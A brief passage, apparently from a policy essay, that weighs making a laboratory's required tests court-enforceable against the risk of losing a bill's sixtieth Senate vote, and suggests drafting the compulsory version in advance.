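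The last change would protect the laboratory's work best, since a court could order a director to carry out a required test. But developers would fight a compulsory evaluator much harder than a voluntary one, and if the change lost the bill its sixtieth vote in the Senate, there would be no laboratory. The sponsors may reasonably accept the weakness for now and write the compulsory version in advance, so that it is ready after the next serious incident.
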